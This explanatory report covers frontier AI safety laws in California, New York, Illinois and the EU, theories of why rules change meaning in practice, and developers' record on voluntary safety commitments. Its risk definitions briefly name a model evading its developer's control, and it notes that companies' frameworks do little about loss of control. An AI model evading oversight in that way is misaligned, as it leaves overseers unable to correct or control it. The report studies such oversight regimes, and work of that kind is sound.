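# What happens to frontier AI safety rules between enactment and enforcement

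## Which frontier AI safety rules exist, and who decides what they mean?

Frontier AI safety rules are laws that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess severe risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a government. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted such laws. The Californian and European rules already bind developers, and the New York and Illinois rules start on 1 January 2027.

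In each place, the legislature left much for others to decide. A company's safety staff decide whether a model has become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, an auditor may decide whether the company kept its word, and an attorney general decides whether to sue. Scholars who study how enacted rules affect behavior use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between what a rule requires, or was meant to achieve, and what the people subject to it do.

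### Which models, and why these developers

The three states define a frontier model the same way, as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Under California's SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by training an older model further. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

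Computing power is a crude proxy for a model's ability, which nobody can measure before the model exists. California's legislators expected this proxy to become outdated, so they required the state's Department of Technology to advise them by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions.

The legislators wrote in the act's opening findings that they feared advanced systems could assist hacking or biological attacks or escape human control, and that they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, likewise interprets the revenue threshold as a way to put the heaviest burden on the developers of the most powerful systems. The legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

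Another reason is that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify*, written with a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer. SB 53 therefore leaves the companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

All three states target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The European term, systemic risk, also covers harmful manipulation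 and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What the laws require

There are three kinds of duties. Evaluation mandates require somebody to test or assess a model. Reporting duties require the developer to give information to the public or the government. Safety commitments are promises that developers write themselves, and the state laws rely most on these.

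SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. This is the state's name for a safety framework, a developer's plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk), the safeguards that follow from them, outside assessors, model weight security, incident response, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Legislators chose the topics but let each company decide how to address them, an approach scholars call management-based regulation. John Bailey defends this choice in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

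New York's law covers the same ten topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them. It is unclear how much this difference in wording will matter, and that will depend a good deal on who enforces it.

When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, which developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. In California, the developer may propose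 another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but in New York the responsible office has to agree to the change.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of supervision.

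Evaluation mandates are most direct in the European Union. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and mitigate its systemic risks, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) explains. (All providers of general-purpose models, advanced or not, have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.)

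The American states have nothing so direct. California State Assembly staff wrote in a committee analysis that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The tests California requires of a company are therefore mostly the ones the company has promised to run.

Illinois comes closer with a yearly audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single this out as the step neither of the other two states took. However, the auditor checks the company's compliance with the framework and disclosure rules, and the act does not require a new test of the model.

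The EU also has a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. No US state has an equivalent. The Act requires every provider of a model that may pose systemic risks to assess and mitigate them, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The Code sets out one detailed way to do this. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed it. In California, each company writes its own framework, whereas the Code's signatories start from a common text and decide what it means for their models.

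### Dates, enforcers and penalties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and its duties started on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to the Californian text (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

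| Law | Whom it covers | Duties begin | Penalties available from | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; Cal OES receives reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can make rules | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
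| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027, for duties then in force | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency also receives reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; extra duties for the most advanced models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover; the office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

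The start dates in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* already need some interpretation. Only the framework and the audit are set to start in 2028, so the transparency reports presumably start when the act takes effect in 2027. But those reports must summarise assessments made under the framework, which Illinois does not require until a year later. This will hardly affect companies that already publish a framework for California, but a newcomer's lawyers would have to decide how to comply.

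The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue. The state penalties for breaking these duties also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish a transparency report and report incidents, but none of the three acts sets a fine for failing to do so.

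### One duty, from statute to penalty

Suppose a large developer in California has promised in its framework to sell any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon only if certain safeguards are in place. Several groups will interpret that promise before it reaches any court.

Legislators first required the company to have thresholds and comply with what it wrote. They did not decide what level of ability counts, since the statute refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". Other loose terms in the same passage include "material modification" and "extensively", as in using a model extensively inside the company.

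An agency would normally narrow such terms through rules or guidance, but in California it has little power to do so. SB 53 lets Cal OES make regulations only on which federal rules may stand in for the state's incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts let the Attorney General make rules on the key definitions, but the final bill dropped that power. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats the statute word for word on the duty to submit summaries of internal-use risk. More rules may come, because in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

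New York's office has firmer authority. It may adopt rules to implement the whole act and may consider further reporting requirements, so an official there could one day define "in detail". California has not settled how detailed a framework should be, and Ziosi lists this among the choices that will shape the law for years. One member of Ziosi's writing group has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, which suggests that only a small group of people interprets these rules.

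The company's policy and legal staff interpret the rule next, and in California theirs is often the first interpretation that counts. They write down what "expert help" means, which tests would reveal it and who signs off. They can change the framework later, but the company must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. They can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

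When a model is ready for release, the safety staff have to apply the text. Test results may be ambiguous if, for example, the model helps with some steps of making a weapon and fails at others. Somebody then has to decide whether that crosses the threshold. The statute requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices" but does not specify who decides or which way to lean when in doubt. Lawyers and political scientists call such room for judgement discretion, and most of it is exercised at this stage, in a meeting that no official attends.

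Outsiders see a developer's decisions only afterwards, if at all. A Californian framework must describe the developer's approach to third-party assessment, and the transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer may state that it used none. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the law forbids retaliation against them. Illinois has similar protections, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York has none.

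From 2028, the Illinois auditor will be the most powerful outside reviewer. The developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted documents and may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", and so has to decide what "substantially" means.

A penalty requires a lawsuit, which only the Attorney General can bring. A judge would then decide whether the company broke its own framework and how severe the breach was. A company is not liable for a misleading statement about its compliance if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The statute has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable, though an attorney general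 might well choose not to sue.

### In force and enforceable

A duty is in force once the law binds the people it covers, and enforceable once somebody has the power to act on a breach. The European Union set the two a year apart for providers of the most advanced models. From 2 August 2025 these providers had to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could not use its formal powers to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order safeguards or impose a fine. A provider that skipped its risk assessment in November 2025 was breaking the law, but the office could do little at the time beyond talking to the provider.

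Its staff received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which were meant to clarify questions and improve the companies' practices. The Commission describes these dialogues as its first tool of choice and expected them to continue, or even intensify, after August 2026. The formal powers would be held in reserve for cases where dialogue is not enough. Providers and officials therefore spent a year working out what an adequate risk assessment looks like before either side could test the question formally. Their shared understanding will probably influence later enforcement.

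The state laws have no such interval, so a state's Attorney General can sue over a duty from the day it begins. Enforcement still requires staff, however. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). By then the Department of Financial Services had opened registration for large developers, who have until 1 January 2027 to register.

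## Why do rules change meaning after they are enacted?

Since the 1970s, political scientists and sociologists have studied how laws change as people apply and obey them, in fields such as job creation, schools, housing, civil rights and privacy. Their explanations cover different stages between a law's enactment and people's conduct under it, so several can be true of the same law.

Early researchers mostly took the meaning of a law as given. Donald Van Meter and Carl Van Horn wrote in *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) that implementation begins only after a decision has set the goals. Researchers therefore asked why officials so often failed to reach a goal that everybody seemed to understand.

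### The arithmetic of joint decisions

Scholars usually date the study of policy implementation from *Implementation* (1973), in which the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky examined a federal jobs program in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration planned to spend about $23 million on public works there and hoped to create some 3,000 jobs. Virtually everyone involved thought the program was a good idea, but three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million and few of the jobs existed.

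Pressman and Wildavsky put much of the blame on the number of times somebody had to agree before the work could go on. They called each agreement a clearance and counted 70. If the clearances are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole program succeeds with probability *p*^70.

| Chance of agreement at each clearance | Chance that all 70 succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 49% |
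| 95% | about 3% |
| 90% | about 0.06% |

If each clearance has a 95% chance of success, fourteen are enough to bring a program's overall chance below one half, even if nobody opposes it. Hill and Hupe explain in their textbook *Implementing Public Policy* that cooperation at each link has to be very close to 100%, because many small deficits add up to a large shortfall.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that clearances are rarely independent and that an official who is refused can ask again. If agreement is 90% likely at each attempt, allowing a second attempt raises the chance of getting each clearance to 99% and the chance of getting all 70 from 0.06% to 49%. With three attempts, the chance of getting all 70 is about 93%. These estimates are generous, since someone who refused for a good reason will probably refuse again. Bowen also pointed out that officials can bundle several clearances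 into one package, use early approvals to win over the hesitant, or drop the parts of a program that cause trouble. Hill and Hupe add that the same people meet repeatedly, which makes game theory a better guide than probability theory.

Ernest Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and found that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The table therefore illustrates a mechanism but is not a sound basis for estimating how often programs fail.

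The more modest claim that extra clearances make a task harder has better support. Paul Sabatier's *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research* (1986) compares two tasks of California's coastal commissions. The commissions could protect scenic views on their own authority, and did so fairly well. They were less successful at opening beaches to the public, which required the cooperation of at least six other agencies.

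The calculation concerns only whether a program survives, but Bowen's last tactic can also change what the program means. An official who needs someone's consent can often get it by accepting a narrower definition or a later deadline, and after a dozen such concessions the program may survive in a form that its legislators would hardly recognize. In frontier AI law this matters most where organizations depend on one another. A developer can publish a safety framework without anyone else's consent, but an audit in Illinois will require a developer and an independent auditor to agree on scope, access and timing.

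### Discretion on the front line

Even after a program has all the clearances it needs, people still have to apply it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Michael Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers, judges and others who deal with the public directly. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out."

Lipsky traced this to the structure of the job. A welfare office has more applicants than its staff can treat as individuals, so the staff sort them into types and develop shortcuts. Managers may officially forbid the shortcuts but still depend on them to get the office's work done. Over time the staff also lower their expectations and come to see what they can manage as the best anyone could offer.

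Even tightly written rules can change meaning when staff apply them. In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects by race, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a strict "1-2-3 rule", but the integration plan did not work. The rule let staff offer an applicant a place only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused all three went to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees disliked the rule, especially because of how it affected the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favored. They interpreted its exceptions very liberally and told favored applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Other applicants' files went missing. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies, or showed unwanted applicants only the worst apartments.

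Veterans Administration hospitals could not treat outpatients, except for people awaiting admission who needed something like a blood test before surgery. Very few of the patients on the pre-admission lists were ever admitted, and Lipsky inferred that doctors were using the lists to get around the rule and treat outpatients. When the agency later allowed outpatient care, one hospital's new program took in 148 patients in five months, while its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved directly from the list to the program.

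Adding rules can even increase discretion, because officials who cannot enforce every rule have to choose which ones to enforce. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic ones, and police officers could not make an arrest for every offense they saw.

Lipsky selected these illustrations and warned that his generalizations would not fit every case equally well. But other research reached similar conclusions. Weatherley and Lipsky (1977) studied a Massachusetts law that promised sweeping reform of special education. They found that the routines school staff used to manage their workloads could together constrain and distort the reform, even if staff did not disagree with the law.

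It is less certain how much of this applies to an AI company. Safety staff there have no queue of clients, and the law regulates their employer, so a convenient reading of a rule may please their managers as well as themselves. But they do make complex judgments under time pressure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on fairness, safety and similar matters in companies. It found that the work had become more professional and routine, but that practitioners often still lacked the training and organizational support to do it well. This resembles the setting Lipsky described but does not prove that the same behavior follows, particularly as the review stopped collecting studies in August 2025, before any of the state laws on frontier AI existed.

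### Ambiguity and conflict

Lipsky's doctors and housing clerks bent rules whose wording was fairly clear. Rules are often vague from the start, sometimes because legislators who disagree can all vote for a vague phrase. Richard Matland proposed in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) that what happens to a policy depends on how ambiguous its goals and methods are and how much the people involved disagree about them. Combining these two factors gives four types of implementation.

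| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mostly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources |
| Political | Low | High | Power |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions, including who takes part |
| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions |

A central authority can run administrative implementation much like a production line, and results vary little from place to place. In political implementation, everyone understands the instruction, but some people do not want to follow it, so getting them to comply takes sanctions or bargaining. In experimental implementation, each site tries something different and may or may not learn from the others. Matland's symbolic type can involve real activity. In a 2016 study of Greek universities, quoted in the blog post *Symbolic implementation*, Zahariadis and Exadaktylos explain that ambiguity gives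 whoever puts the law into practice room to interpret it, and that under high conflict the strongest local coalition prevails.

Parts of a single AI law can differ in how clear they are and how much conflict they cause. The duty to publish a framework is clear, and few developers resist it. An order from the European Commission to withdraw a model would also be clear, but the company would probably fight it. There is no established method for measuring whether a model might evade human control, though most of the people involved would like one. Deciding whether a finished model has crossed a threshold may start as a shared technical problem and become a dispute when a release date is near, because the answer then costs somebody money. Conflict can therefore rise after enactment even if the text of the law stays the same.

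The grid classifies cases better than it predicts them, because an analyst often cannot tell how much conflict a phrase will cause until the conflict has begun. Sabatier wrote in a later chapter on higher education that theoretical work on implementation had essentially stopped in the late 1980s, and he counted Matland's article among the unsuccessful attempts to revive it. That seems a little harsh, since the grid helps explain why the same company may follow one section of an act strictly and treat the next as optional.

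### Policies that stay on paper

In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many policies and offices because the outside world expects them. A school needs certified teachers and a recognized curriculum for parents and the state to regard it as a proper school, whatever the effect on learning. When such structures get in the way of daily work, managers tend to keep these structures separate from the work itself, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

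Their article was mainly theoretical, and later researchers had to work out when decoupling occurs. In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. In means-ends decoupling, it follows the policy conscientiously, but doing so contributes little to the policy's purpose. An AI developer engages in the first kind if it promises to test whether its model helps with biological weapons and then skips the test. It engages in the second if it runs the test every time, but a good score is weak evidence of what a malicious user could achieve.

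Bromley and Powell expected closer monitoring to leave fewer organizations ignoring their own policies but more following policies that don't achieve their purpose, above all in fields where results are hard to measure. This is a problem for regulators because an audit that compares a company's conduct with its promises can catch a skipped test but will miss a useless one. The staff who run the useless test may be sincere, in which case there is no wrongdoing for an employee to report. Detecting the problem takes someone who can question the test itself.

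### How the regulated come to define compliance

In Meyer and Rowan's account, the organization makes itself look respectable while the law stays the same. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that the law changes too. Her theory of legal endogeneity describes how the organizations subject to a law help create the standard by which courts later judge them.

The process begins with vague wording. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination in employment without defining it, and it did not require employers to set up internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers had to advise their employers on how to stay out of court. They recommended grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations, which resembled the legal system's idea of fair process. Employers copied one another until these measures looked like ordinary good practice. Employers'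 lawyers then cited the measures in court as evidence of fair treatment, and judges began to agree, which gave the remaining employers a sound reason to adopt them.

Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced this sequence for grievance procedures in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999). They compared advice in personnel journals, the spread of the procedures among employers and federal court decisions. Personnel professionals were promoting the procedures as protection against lawsuits well before the courts gave that claim much support. The courts later accepted this claim, partly because so many employers had adopted the procedures. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by pointing to their complaint procedures.

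A larger study from 2011, *When organizations rule* by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It distinguished between judges mentioning an employer's policy or procedure, treating it as relevant to the case, and deferring to it. Judges deferred when they inferred from the mere presence of a policy or procedure that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on features of an organization that they could not observe directly.

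Linda Krieger, Rachel Best and Edelman reported in 2015, in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, that employers were much more likely to prevail when judges relied uncritically on such structures. The study cannot fully show that deference caused the victories, because a judge who already favored the employer might have mentioned its grievance procedure to justify the result. Some of the procedures also presumably did prevent discrimination, but a judge who never asks whether a procedure works cannot tell which ones did.

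The finding about unobservable features should worry AI regulators, because judges can't observe a model's catastrophic risk, just as they can't observe a company's motives. But the process Edelman describes involved thousands of employers and lawsuits over several decades, while frontier AI has only a handful of large developers. Only an attorney general can sue them for penalties under the state acts, so regulators and auditors may defer to companies long before a judge can. In California the process also starts further along, because each company writes its own framework.

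### Failure or useful adaptation?

Many scholars dispute that every change in a rule's meaning is a loss, and the disagreement has split the field into "top-down" and "bottom-up" camps since the early 1980s.

Top-down scholars start with the enacted decision and ask how far officials and regulated parties carried it out. The British writers Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn defended this approach on democratic grounds, since voters elected the people who made the policy. Bottom-up scholars start with what the people dealing with a problem are trying to do. Susan Barrett and Colin Fudge wrote that any compromise looks like failure if implementation means putting a policy into effect, but that compromise is one way to implement a policy if implementation means getting something done.

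Some evidence favors the bottom-up view. Benny Hjern and colleagues studied job training in Sweden and concluded that its success depended far more on skilled individuals in local networks than on central government. Kenneth Hanf found that energy policy and fuel prices did more for pollution control in Dutch firms than the pollution programs did. A researcher who started from the pollution statute would probably have missed this. Wildavsky later moved some way toward this view. A chapter he and Giandomenico Majone added to a later edition of *Implementation* treated implementation as evolution, in which policies change as people learn from trying to apply them.

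Sabatier, a leading top-down scholar, conceded several of these points but thought that bottom-up scholars underestimated legislators. A bottom-up researcher who interviewed officials at the California coastal commissions would have found them sympathetic to conservation but would not have looked into why. The drafters of the coastal law had arranged the appointments so that sympathetic people would get the jobs. Legislators can thus shape discretion without dictating each decision, by choosing who exercises it and who may challenge it.

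Sabatier also abandoned part of the original top-down position. He and Daniel Mazmanian had listed six conditions for effective implementation, including clear and consistent objectives. Researchers applied the list to more than twenty cases and found that very few programs had such objectives. Sabatier suggested asking instead whether a program's results were acceptable on each of its goals. The timing of evaluations also mattered. American programs for disadvantaged schoolchildren looked like failures in early evaluations but considerably better after a decade, because their supporters had used the bad results to strengthen the law. Any verdict on California's frontier AI duties is still early, because they are less than a year old.

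Both camps have to decide what to measure against. Hill and Hupe ask how anyone could tell a useful compromise from an abandoned objective without referring to somebody's goals. RAND's *Designing Implementation to Match Policy Situation* recommends that officials follow a detailed program in some circumstances, adapt as they go in others, and sometimes mix the two. That advice is sensible, but it leaves open who decides when a company may adapt.

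In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made the classic case against literal enforcement. They observed that legislators often write uniform rules with the worst firms in mind, and that inspectors then apply them to decent firms in situations where the rules do little good. Managers treated this way become resentful, do the minimum, share less information and contest more citations. A good inspector overlooks a trivial violation and gets help with a serious danger in return. The argument has force in AI, where a test fixed by statute could be obsolete within months. But it depends on inspectors knowing a firm well enough to recognize which violations are trivial, and few regulators yet know a frontier developer that well.

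Research on corporate privacy officers offers the closest parallel to AI safety staff, and researchers disagree sharply. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. They found some of the most ambitious practices in the United States, where the law was vague and the regulator active. Privacy officers there used the uncertainty to win authority and budgets, telling their superiors that following the letter of the law would not be enough to keep the company safe. In this account, ambiguity led companies to do more than a precise rule would have required.

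Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and lawyers as well, and reached bleaker conclusions. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman reported that the privacy officers' broad ideas had seldom reached the people who designed products, many of whom thought privacy meant little more than giving users notice or encrypting their data. Waldman later applied Edelman's theory to privacy and argued that companies were producing assessments, policies and records that officials risked mistaking for actual protection.

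Both accounts could be accurate, since they describe different levels of a company. Both rely on interviews with people who agreed to talk, so neither shows how common each pattern is. Waldman's evidence matters more for the implementation gap, because the law is meant to change what engineers do. But Bamberger and Mulligan show that a vague rule can strengthen employees who take the rule's purpose seriously, provided that someone outside the company is also applying pressure.

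On balance, the best way to judge a reinterpretation is by its effect on the danger the rule was meant to reduce. A developer that replaces an outdated test with a more revealing one has departed from its old framework but served the law's purpose. Raising a capability threshold because a new model is about to cross it probably defeats that purpose, unless the developer has learned something new about the danger. The two changes may look alike on paper, because in both cases the company publishes a revised framework and a justification. Telling them apart requires evidence about the test, the timing and who made the decision.

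### What frontier AI can test

If these scholars are right, the following should happen as the new laws take effect:

- **Joint decisions.** Developers will carry out on time the duties they can perform alone, such as publishing a framework. Duties that require several organizations to agree, such as independent audits, will arrive later or in a narrower form.
- **Front-line discretion.** As releases become more frequent, safety staff will rely more on routines and less on fresh judgment. More detailed rules will move their discretion to exceptions and definitions without removing it.
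- **Ambiguity and conflict.** Companies will behave much alike where a duty is clear and cheap. They will differ most over loosely worded duties, and their readings will become more convenient when a release is at stake.
- **Decoupling.** Where outsiders can check, broken promises will become rarer. Tests that companies run faithfully, but that reveal little about danger, will make up more of the remaining gap.
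- **Legal endogeneity.** Regulators, auditors and eventually judges will accept the kinds of document that developers already produce as proof of adequate care, often without asking whether they reduce risk.
- **Adaptation.** Vague duties will lead to better safety work where a company's safety staff have authority and an active regulator behind them. Elsewhere they will lead mainly to paperwork, and engineers will describe less change than the safety officers do.

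## Have developers kept safety commitments that no law enforced?

Before any law on frontier AI took effect, developers made safety promises to governments and published their own safety policies. Nobody could fine a company for breaking these commitments, so developers' record of keeping them is the closest thing to a baseline for judging what the new laws add. The largest developers have publicly shown that they did much of what they promised, but they have also loosened some of their most important promises.

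### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publicly report their models' abilities and limits. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. The three-page document did not specify what would count as keeping the commitments.

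Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

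The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ only because Palantir has a zero in the text but full marks in the score table. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments.

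The highest score, 92% for labeling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but doing so also helps them advertise those models.

The signatories said they would keep these 2023 promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The promises remained in place after Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now address some of the same issues, and it is unclear how much of what they promised any company still regards as binding.

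### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had done so and six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. These six are the clearest cases of a broken promise in either set of commitments, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

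The researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher scored each area, and others then checked the scores for consistency.

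The median was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. These scores look dismal partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A more useful comparison is with 54%, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks. Most companies could therefore have promised far more without inventing anything. (SaferAI, the organization behind the study, disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.)

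The companies' weakest areas were identifying and analyzing risks, with median scores of 16% and 17%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. None stated how likely a disaster of a given size would have to be before it became unacceptable. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

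The Seoul promises are now partly obsolete, because SB 53 requires safety frameworks and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice also commit to having them.

### What the scores leave out

Both studies measure what companies disclose. In the White House study, a zero means the researchers found too little public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, so the low score for that commitment could reflect secrecy as well as neglect. Errors can also favor a company. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

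The framework study is even less direct evidence of conduct, because it scores only the text of promises. A company can earn points for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model. The two studies measured different things against different standards, so the difference between 53% and 18% is not evidence of a decline. Neither study can show whether a promise changed what a company did.

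There is less evidence about how developers have acted. Stelling and colleagues point out, for example, that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, although xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model.

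In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and found a few small breaches, which Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the breaches posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The argument may well be right, but the change also shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

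### How three developers rewrote their promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times, five of them in 2026.

The most important promise in the original policy was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the abilities of Anthropic's models outran its safeguards (Anthropic, 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Under a footnote in the policy, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state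 racing toward a catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

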